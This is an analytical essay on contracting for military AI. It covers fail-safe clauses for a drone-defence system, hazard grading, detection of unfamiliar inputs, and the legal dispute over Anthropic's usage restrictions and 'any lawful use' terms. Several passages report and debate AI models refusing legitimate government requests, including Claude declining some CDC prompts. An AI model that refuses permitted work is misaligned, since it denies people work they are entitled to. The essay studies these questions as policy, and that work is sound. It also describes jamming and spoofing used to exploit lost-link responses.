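The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and any other relevant constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. This fail-safe rule also covers base-defence systems, although they are exempt from senior review.

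The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the current text replaced, limited time but not area. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the wording on testing and training is softer. They once had to "ensure" that weapons behave as required, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence". A contract should give figures instead, such as 20 seconds of flight and 2 kilometres from the launcher.

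The contract also needs a rule for choosing between terminating and seeking input. If the link is down, no operator can answer, so the system can comply only by terminating. The contract should require the same when an operator does not respond.

The 2012 directive was stricter than its successor about lost communications links. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and engage targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected them. The 2023 text dropped this sentence. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would restore it and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Schiff's wording is short enough to use in a contract almost unchanged.

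A fail-safe clause could still let a weapon that loses its data link carry on towards a target that a person chose, and some designers want that. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the link failed, according to Just Security. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could also adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact with their pilots. An enemy with a jammer could defeat every interceptor if they all aborted when their links failed. But an operator who has lost the link cannot call back an interceptor that is heading for a helicopter. A sensible compromise is to let an interceptor continue only if a person approved its target.

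The 2023 directive also made fail-safes more important by extending the exemption for base defence to networked defence, with launchers away from the base. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption was based on the assumption that people were beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand. If a launcher on a hill 10 kilometres away malfunctions, nobody is there to do that.

### How safety standards grade a hazard

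The directive requires system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 Pentagon standard that ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then add engineered safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. An override depends heavily on warnings and training, so under this ranking it should not do a job that a fail-safe could do.

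Engineers grade a hazard by combining its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, with its probability, from improbable to frequent. A possible death counts as catastrophic. Under the earlier illustrative figures, the drone system would launch at about one passing aircraft in 1,500. A base with ten passes a day would have two or three wrong launches a year, which the standard would grade as a high risk. Even if another safeguard stopped 99 in 100 of them, an air force with twelve such bases could expect about six wrong launches over 20 years. A low error rate in the recognition software is therefore not enough, even with an operator checking.

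Software gets a second grade, based on how much control it has. The table applies the standard's five categories to the drone system, considering only failures that could kill.

| Software control category | Example in the drone system | Scrutiny required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software launches, and nothing can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
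| Semi-autonomous | The software launches, but an independent mechanism has time to stop it | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Something else must complete the launch command, with several independent safeguards behind it | The same, without the code analysis |
| Influential | The software informs an operator, who can avoid an accident without it | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
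| No safety impact | The software writes a weekly summary | None |

Learned components fit this scheme badly. Analysing code is a good way to find mistakes in a launch sequence, but a recognition model's behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers set in training, which engineers can't read line by line. They also can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a helicopter" to a particular part of the design. The standard states that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data. It is even harder to determine for a learned model, because the model's error rate depends on the weather and on which aircraft the enemy flies.

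Under the scheme, an integrator can move the model to a less demanding category by surrounding it with independent safeguards. Most of the burden of proof then falls on simpler parts that engineers can analyse. The buyer should check that the safeguards really are independent, and should not count a single operator, who may be tired, as several redundant mechanisms.

British practice relies more on argument. Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the 1990s the standard also sorted software into four integrity levels, but the UK Ministry of Defence moved to broader goals in 2004. The ministry's JSP 936 treats 00-056 as relevant because AI always works inside a larger system. For the software itself, JSP 936 refers to a companion standard, 00-055, which covers machine learning but no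 other kind of AI.

A safety case can accommodate a learned model more easily than a fixed list of code checks can, but it can also become a mere paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A contract can guard against this by requiring a test for each claim in the safety case.

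### A specimen clause

For the drone system, the clause could read as follows, with invented figures in its schedule:

> On each trigger in the schedule, the system shall begin the stated response within the stated time, without any action by a person. It shall maintain that response until the duty operator restores normal operation. The console shall show the trigger and the response. Jamming, spoofing and other enemy action do not excuse a failure to respond.

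| Trigger | Response | Maximum delay | Fault-injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher loses its wire to the console | Launch block | 0.5 seconds | Testers pull the cable at set points, including midway through a launch sequence |
| An interceptor loses its radio link for 1 second | It continues if a person approved the target, and otherwise diverts to a disposal area | 0.5 seconds | Testers jam the link in simulated and real flights, in both modes |
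| Radar and camera place an object over 50 metres apart, or a transponder replies from a track labelled "drone" | A launch at that track needs human approval | 0.5 seconds | Testers falsify one sensor at a time in recorded tracks |
| Visibility, rain or light leaves the tested range | Reduced defence | 5 seconds | Testers feed in false weather readings, then replay recordings made in fog |
| A detector flags an object as unfamiliar | A launch at that track needs human approval | 0.5 seconds | The air force replays images of objects that the integrator has not seen |
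| An interceptor has flown for 20 seconds or 2 kilometres | It diverts to a disposal area | 0.5 seconds | A simulated target keeps out of reach |
| Supervision mode has run for 30 minutes without renewal | Approval mode, after a 5-minute warning | 1 second | Testers leave the console alone |
| The recognition software freezes or mislabels a set of known images | Reduced defence, while the last accepted version reloads | 0.5 seconds, then 5 minutes to reload | Testers stop the program, then corrupt an update |

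Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how it responds. It is worth doing because fail-safes can fail too. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew on for 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control.

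The threshold for sensor disagreement matters as much as the response to it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and false readings contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more while the flaps are up. A requirement to "cross-check sensors" would have let the supplier choose that figure.

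Faults also tend to occur together. A jammer may cut the interceptor's radio and confuse the radar at the same moment, and the two triggers require different responses. The contract should rank the responses so that the system doesn't switch back and forth between them. The eight triggers make 28 pairs, few enough to test them all in simulation.

The 2023 directive refers to a "state transition matrix", which sets out how a system can move from one operating state to another. After a change to the system, the Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states. A change to the matrix may require a retest of the whole system. If the integrator has to deliver the matrix with the product, the air force can check whether an update has created a new path from "standby" to "fire".

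### When the model is wrong and confident

Most of the triggers in the table would do nothing if the software labelled a helicopter with a broken transponder as a drone, with 99 per cent confidence, in fine weather and with the sensors agreeing on its location. A rule that blocked low-confidence launches would not help either, because the model calculates the score from the image and can give a wrong label a high score. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that meant nothing to people but that image classifiers labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a very common type of classifier will give such scores to some inputs far from anything in its training data.

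Researchers have therefore built separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (2024), Kai Xu and colleagues tested one on a standard image classifier with 1,000 categories. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the detector rated the unfamiliar one as stranger about 97 per cent of the time when it clearly differed from the training images, and about 81 per cent of the time when it resembled them.

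The detector would be less useful at an air base than these percentages suggest. An operator sees one object at a time, so the detector needs a fixed threshold. If its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar images would miss about 18 per cent of the clearly different images and about two thirds of the lookalikes. Lookalikes are the greater danger here because a system trained to recognise drones is more likely to confuse one with a small helicopter than with a cow.

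Larger models do better at detecting unfamiliar objects. Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported in 2021 that training models first on a very large image collection raised the score on one hard test from 85 to 96 per cent. The drone system's base model has had such training, so it should benefit. However, some of the "unfamiliar" objects in a test like this may resemble images in the large collection, while the enemy's next drone may not.

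Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath showed in 2021 that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs it will receive. A supplier therefore can't keep a promise to detect "any input outside the training data", but it can promise a result on a list of objects and conditions. On the figures above, it might offer to flag 80 per cent of clearly different objects and a third of lookalikes, with false flags on at most 5 per cent of familiar tracks. The air force should add objects that the supplier hasn't seen, and update the list as new drones appear.

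JSP 936 sets a related requirement for civilian robotic and autonomous systems that the ministry buys for military use. Projects must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, and test how far the AI's performance drops. If the integrator first sold its drone detector to airports, this means testing it against smoke, decoys and drones painted to look like birds.

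Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors, because the software can also misidentify familiar objects, such as a helicopter at dusk. Catching that kind of error takes evidence from another source, such as radar measurements of the object's size or rotor movement. If the camera software is wrong about one aircraft in 1,000 and the radar check misses one in ten of those errors, the error will go undetected for one aircraft in 10,000. That figure holds only if the radar check works as well on aircraft that confuse the camera as on others, and it may not, because conditions such as heavy rain could impair both.

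The written alerts need their own fail-safe. JSP 936 warns that generative AI may mislead operators with credible but incorrect outputs, and a fluent sentence about a "hostile quadcopter" might persuade an operator more than a bare label would. The console could discard any alert that contradicts the measured track and show only the measurements.

### False trips, jamming and hardware limits

Every trigger will sometimes trip without good reason. If the base sees 200 tracks a day and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, there will be ten false trips a day. If each one blocked all launches for ten minutes, the base would be undefended for 100 minutes a day. If each one only required human approval for that track, approval would take about a minute of the operator's time. An unreliable trigger should therefore have a mild response, which is why only a few triggers in the table affect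 the whole system.

Crews who suffer frequent false trips will also look for a way around the fail-safe. Warships have an official one, a "battle short" switch that bypasses some protective cut-outs in combat, when losing the use of the equipment would be worse than damaging it. The air force may want a similar switch, in which case the contract should specify which fail-safes it bypasses, who may use it and how the console shows that it is on.

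An enemy can set off a fail-safe on purpose. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's control link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unconfirmed. But the method is plausible, and an enemy could use it to exploit a drone's lost-link response.

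A contract should make the supplier responsible for failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys. The 2023 directive includes their effects in its definition of "failure", and the last sentence of the specimen clause follows that approach. The definition also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. Scharre reads this as accepting that some failures will occur. The air force should therefore test how well each safe state defends the base, as well as how quickly the system reaches it. The enemy will use a cheap jammer if it can push the system into a state that stops no drones.

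Kelly's bill would require independent testing under jamming and spoofing, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. That rule would not cover the drone system. The Senate committee's draft would give the Pentagon's operational test office a broad duty to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. An air force that wants these tests would do well to require and fund them in the contract.

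Tall and colleagues recommend building critical fail-safes into the AI system itself. That works for a frozen program or a missing sensor, but it protects poorly against errors the model makes with high confidence, because the faulty component would be checking its own output. The final safeguard should be hardware that doesn't depend on the model. Naval guns have cut-outs that prevent them from firing into their own ship, regardless of the fire-control computer's commands. Some American space rockets carry a separate unit, with its own satellite receivers, that destroys the rocket if it leaves its planned corridor. The drone system could have a fixed arc covering the civilian approach path, within which the launchers cannot fire, and a timer that ends every interceptor's flight.

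Because such limits are crude, they are easy to test and easy for an enemy to exploit. A drone that flies down the civilian approach path is safe from the launchers, so the base needs another defence there, such as soldiers with guns or a jammer of its own. A drone that broadcasts a false transponder reply can make the system wait for human approval, but an operator can still give that approval. The air force will have to accept some of these gaps to avoid shooting down an airliner.

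The limits must also be independent in practice. A no-fire arc that gets the launcher's direction from the recognition computer will fail when that computer does. As part of the acceptance test, testers should switch the computer off, then make it send false directions, and check in each case that the launcher still does not fire into the arc.

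## Limits set by the supplier and the "any lawful use" clause

A supplier may also want the buyer to keep humans in control. The developer of the base model in the drone defence system might license it on condition that no weapon launches without human approval. Such a condition is a usage restriction, a term in which the buyer promises not to use a product for a stated purpose. This one would permit approval mode but forbid supervision mode. An air force that learned of the restriction after delivery would have paid for a mode it couldn't use.

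If the air force breaks its promise, the interceptor still launches, and the developer can only complain afterwards. A technical block, by contrast, prevents the product from doing a task, even one that the contract permits. In the drone system, the developer's options would look like this:

| Limit | Who applies it | What happens when an operator attempts a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restriction | The air force, by keeping its promise | Nothing at the time, though the developer may have a claim later |
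| Refusal trained into the model | The model, wherever it runs | The model declines, for example, to write an alert that recommends a launch |
| Supplier-run filter | The developer, on servers it controls | The filter stops the request or the answer, but can't reach software that runs only at the base |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer, by closing the account | The hosted model stops working for every use, including permitted ones |

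Blocks are less precise than promises, because a model learns from examples what to refuse and may refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The air force should treat a refusal during an attack on an air base as a fault like any other and add it to the triggers in the fail-safe clause, so that the system goes to reduced defence if the model declines to label an object.

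### From prototype agreement to supply-chain risk

Anthropic's prototype agreement of July 2025 was to run for two years. By then, US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for about a year, partly through other contractors' products. Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

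That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address.

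On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that extended the Pentagon's position to all its contracts for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reports that the memo gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" wording to these contracts. It also directed the department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical blocks as well as contract terms. The wording supports her reading, because a model that refuses a lawful request limits its use whether or not the contract mentions refusals.

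Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

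Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and his department set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems. The talks continued, though, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

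Michael's case relied partly on an incident during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about how it was using Claude. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael also said that in December, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two restrictions if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He was right to worry about this, because the operator in the drone example has 20 seconds to decide, which is too little time to call the company.

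### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms allowed any lawful use and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance, intelligence oversight and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment on 2 March. It provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

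The opening phrase has two possible meanings. It could mean that the ban is consistent with the law and applies in full. Or it could mean that the ban goes only as far as the law does, so the contract would allow any surveillance the law permits. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published wording favours the second reading, because it defines the limits by reference to authorities that the Pentagon interprets. If so, the sentence adds little beyond grounds to sue for breach of contract. The drafters could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "even where the law would permit it".

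The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise a foreign official's messages, and the summary names 40 Americans who wrote to him. The analyst intended to monitor only the official. The published wording doesn't define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could say the 40 names were incidental. Tillipman suggests either a definition that covers such foreseeable results or a procedure for handling them. For example, a clause could require the system to mask the names of Americans unless a named officer asks for them and gives a reason. An inspector could then count the requests without having to establish what anyone intended.

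OpenAI also says that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today". Like a dated reference to Directive 3000.09, this wording stops the Pentagon from loosening the agreement by rewriting its own policy. But the Pentagon would still decide, at the time of use, what the old text means. The 2023 directive also wouldn't impose much of a limit, since it would allow the drone system to run in supervision mode. Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare might well have prohibited that.

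OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is the easiest of OpenAI's published limits to test, because anyone with access to the list of accounts could check it.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical blocks. It says that the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI runs and updates the filters, with its own cleared staff involved. The filters could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a promise can't do. But the published terms don't settle what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. The January memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the lawful use to go ahead, and Altman told employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". So that the protection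 doesn't depend on the buyer's patience, a contract needs a clause stating whether the filters or the right to any lawful use prevails.

### The released contract papers

By May the Pentagon had also reached follow-up agreements with Google and xAI for its classified networks, but much less is public about their terms. The best evidence on any of the deals comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the July 2025 agreements as closer to a partnership than a sale of software. All four companies agreed to brief officials on their models, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their products.

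The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February agreement. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the terms are as firm as OpenAI says.

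The most disputed text concerns refusals. An updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract, numbered P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase was in the final contract. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said it "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

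The government's account changed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the records request excluded drafts and that none of the released papers were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract. Hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The denials may well be accurate, but neither party has published the final text, and the government redacted the corresponding passage in the 27 February update. But according to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

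"Minimal refusal rates" would have been a poor contract term for both sides. It gives no figure and doesn't identify the requests it covers, so the Pentagon could not have shown a breach and OpenAI could not have shown compliance. A better version would attach two sets of requests, one that the model must carry out and one that it must refuse. As with the override test, 300 successes in a row on requests drawn at random from the first set would be good evidence of a refusal rate below one in 100. The second set would record the supplier's limits, so the buyer would know them before signing.

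### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, section 3252 of the defence code, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that officials had denied the company a fair process and unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism.

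Lin's decision depended heavily on the fact that Anthropic's restrictions on defence use were, in her words, "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had no means to access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, although Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left trust as the only concern specific to Anthropic, and Lin found that the government's distrust came mainly from the company's criticism. She did not give Anthropic a right to sell on its own terms, and she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

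The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to "deny" or disrupt its function. Congress required challenges under this act to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

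Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the technical blocks that Lin had found missing. He wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This is a fair point about future models, but Lin had found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, so they could reject one that refused too much.

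The majority also decided that the act does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association critical of the ruling, explains that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a company that openly trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating the product to deny a function. Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". That reading would not cover a published usage policy, because publishing it involves no deception.

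Henderson's argument is stronger. The majority's reading would cover nearly every commercial AI model, since they all come with some trained refusals. It would also cover OpenAI, which says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's use. Those filters would give it more technical power to deny a function than Anthropic had over Claude in defence systems. The Secretary would then decide which supplier's refusals count as a threat. The majority can answer that Congress chose the words "any person" instead of repeating "adversary" from the older law. That choice explains why the act can reach an American company, but does little to clarify what the company must do to fall within it.

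The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the statutes differ. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges disagree about motive, however. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when it refused a contract term. This explains the timing of the Pentagon's action, but not why officials went so far beyond ending a contract, with a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which were also before Lin's court. Henderson did not decide the free speech question because, in her view, the statute had not authorised the exclusion.

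On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that no other appeals court can revisit the question because Congress gave this one exclusive jurisdiction (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

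For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in effect. A company negotiating a usage restriction with the Pentagon therefore has to consider that it could lose more than the contract if it refuses to drop the restriction.

### Refusals in the GSA drafts

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to address refusals in its standard clause. The March 2026 draft included a licence for any lawful government purpose and, as Tillipman reports, would have barred AI systems from refusing requests "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". A supplier would have had to remove both its contractual restrictions and the refusals that enforced them.

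Compliance with that ban would have been hard to test. A model might refuse because its developer chose to forbid a subject, because the law forbids it, or because the model misclassified an innocent request. The draft prohibited only refusals based on discretionary policy, but a refusal looks the same in each case. A tester would have to find out why the developer trained the model as it did, and the developer may not know which part of the training caused a particular refusal.

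The June draft narrowed the licence to the particular contract or order, which reduced what a supplier has to allow. If an agency buys a model to summarise maintenance reports, the model can refuse to suggest bombing targets without depriving the agency of anything it paid for. A supplier can therefore protect a limit by agreeing a precise purpose for the order. This is safer than relying on a separate usage policy, which GSA's final clause would override. But the narrower licence doesn't ensure that the model will do all the work within the order, so an agency that cares about this should add its own list of requests and a maximum refusal rate.

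### Should a supplier have any say?

The Pentagon's position was more than a demand for convenience. Set out in steps, the case for leaving military use entirely to elected government runs as follows:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to people whom voters can remove, within limits set by legislatures and courts.
2. A usage restriction gives part of that decision to a company that voters can't remove.
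3. Armed forces need to know in advance that their equipment will perform every lawful task they may require of it.
4. Military contracts should therefore allow every lawful use, and any further limits should come from legislation.

Anthropic accepted most of the first premise. Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. Some critics of military AI share the concern behind the second premise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) relies mostly on the third premise and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

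The clause's weak point is the word "lawful", which at the moment of use means whatever the department's own lawyers believe to be lawful, and their reasoning may be secret. From 2006 the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under secret court orders. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. An "any lawful use" clause would not have hindered the programme during those nine years. Defenders of the clause can reply that public institutions eventually stopped the programme, and that a company's restriction is a poor substitute because the company can drop it whenever a rival offers better terms. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly argues that Congress should settle such questions. These are good reasons to give public institutions the final say, but relying on them offers little protection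 in the years before Congress or a court acts.

A supplier can give three reasons for limiting how the government uses its model. First, a company may choose what it sells, and defence contractors already restrict how the government uses their products. Second, the supplier knows things about its model that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Third, a use can be lawful and still be unsafe or wrong, especially if the law is older than the technology. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, published by the human rights institute IHRB, warns that relying on a government's narrow reading of "lawful" can undermine human rights. If these arguments are right, the company may decline to support lawful uses it considers unsafe or wrong, and the government may buy from someone else.

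In this dispute, the government seemed able to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its agreement within hours. But only a few companies make the most capable models, and if they all adopted the same restriction, they would in effect be making military policy without a vote. Dependence on a supplier makes this problem worse. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. If every supplier did refuse, Congress could pass a law compelling them to supply, which would at least put the matter to a vote.

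A supplier's claim to know its model better than the buyer does is a weaker reason for restricting weapons use than it may seem. A developer knows how often its model mislabels a helicopter, but not how the whole drone system behaves when the model is combined with a radar check and a no-fire arc. The air force can test the whole system itself, so a restriction based on reliability should end when the system passes an agreed test. No test would remove an objection to mass surveillance, because part of that objection applies even when the surveillance works reliably.

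Together, these arguments support a supplier's right to refuse a use before signing the contract much more strongly than they support giving the supplier any role during an operation.

### A restriction for the drone system

Even a supplier that wins the argument over principle can lose it in the drafting. "Lethal autonomous warfare" leaves plenty to dispute. An enemy drone has nobody on board, so shooting one down may not be lethal, although a falling interceptor could kill someone. Supervision mode counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, yet an operator can stop every launch. An article in Lawfare that supported Anthropic's lawsuit also advised the company that its red lines needed refinement. In the drone contract, a more precise restriction could read:

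> The buyer shall not use supervision mode while crewed aircraft have permission to enter the defended airspace. This restriction ends when the system passes the mixed-traffic test in the schedule. The supplier shall not block, filter or suspend the system to enforce this restriction. The supplier shall list, before signature, every type of request that the model is trained to refuse.

The first sentence depends on the console's mode and the status of the airspace, both of which the air force already records, so nobody has to ask the developer for permission or decide during an attack what "autonomous" means. The second sentence gives the integrator a reason to improve the system, and the third protects the air force from discovering a refusal when it most needs the system.

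By accepting the last sentence, the developer gives up its power to prevent a breach and has to rely on records afterwards. That is reasonable for a weapon that must act within seconds, but not for a restriction on surveillance. The developer would probably never see the records, the people under surveillance would not know to complain, and a filter that delayed an analyst's search by an hour would rarely cause a death. For surveillance, a supplier has good reason to insist on a technical block, and a buyer that means to keep its promise loses little by agreeing to one.

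## Keeping the system running when the supplier or model changes

A supplier that has given up the power to block its product can still stop supplying it. The developer in the drone defence example may retire the base model, or the recognition software firm may go bankrupt. Business continuity means keeping a capability available through such events, or restoring it within an agreed time. A fail-safe, by contrast, only limits the harm from a fault, often by giving up some capability. If the recognition software freezes, the fail-safe puts the system into reduced defence, and the continuity clause sets how soon the air force must get working software back.

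The clause needs to set a maximum time without full service and a minimum level of defence during that time. For the drone system, these might be 72 hours and reduced defence with four operators on shift.

### What can interrupt supply

| Event | Example in the drone system | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The recognition software firm closes and its engineers leave | Escrow, and a successor that already knows the system |
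| Withdrawal | The developer stops serving military customers | A notice period, and a right to keep using the delivered copy |
| Retirement of a version | The developer shuts down the version that passed the acceptance test | Overlapping access to the old and new versions |
| Government ban | The air force's own government forbids the developer's products | A second model that has already passed the tests |
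| Export controls | A foreign government stops the developer from sending updates abroad | A local copy, with the right and the skills to modify it |
| Loss of hosting | The cloud company's data centre burns down | A copy at the base or with another host |

A supplier can withdraw without breaking its contract. Google was the main industry partner on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When thousands of its employees protested, Google refused to cancel the contract, and probably had no right to, but it did not seek follow-on work (Trope, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). Palantir, a data analytics company, soon took over (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

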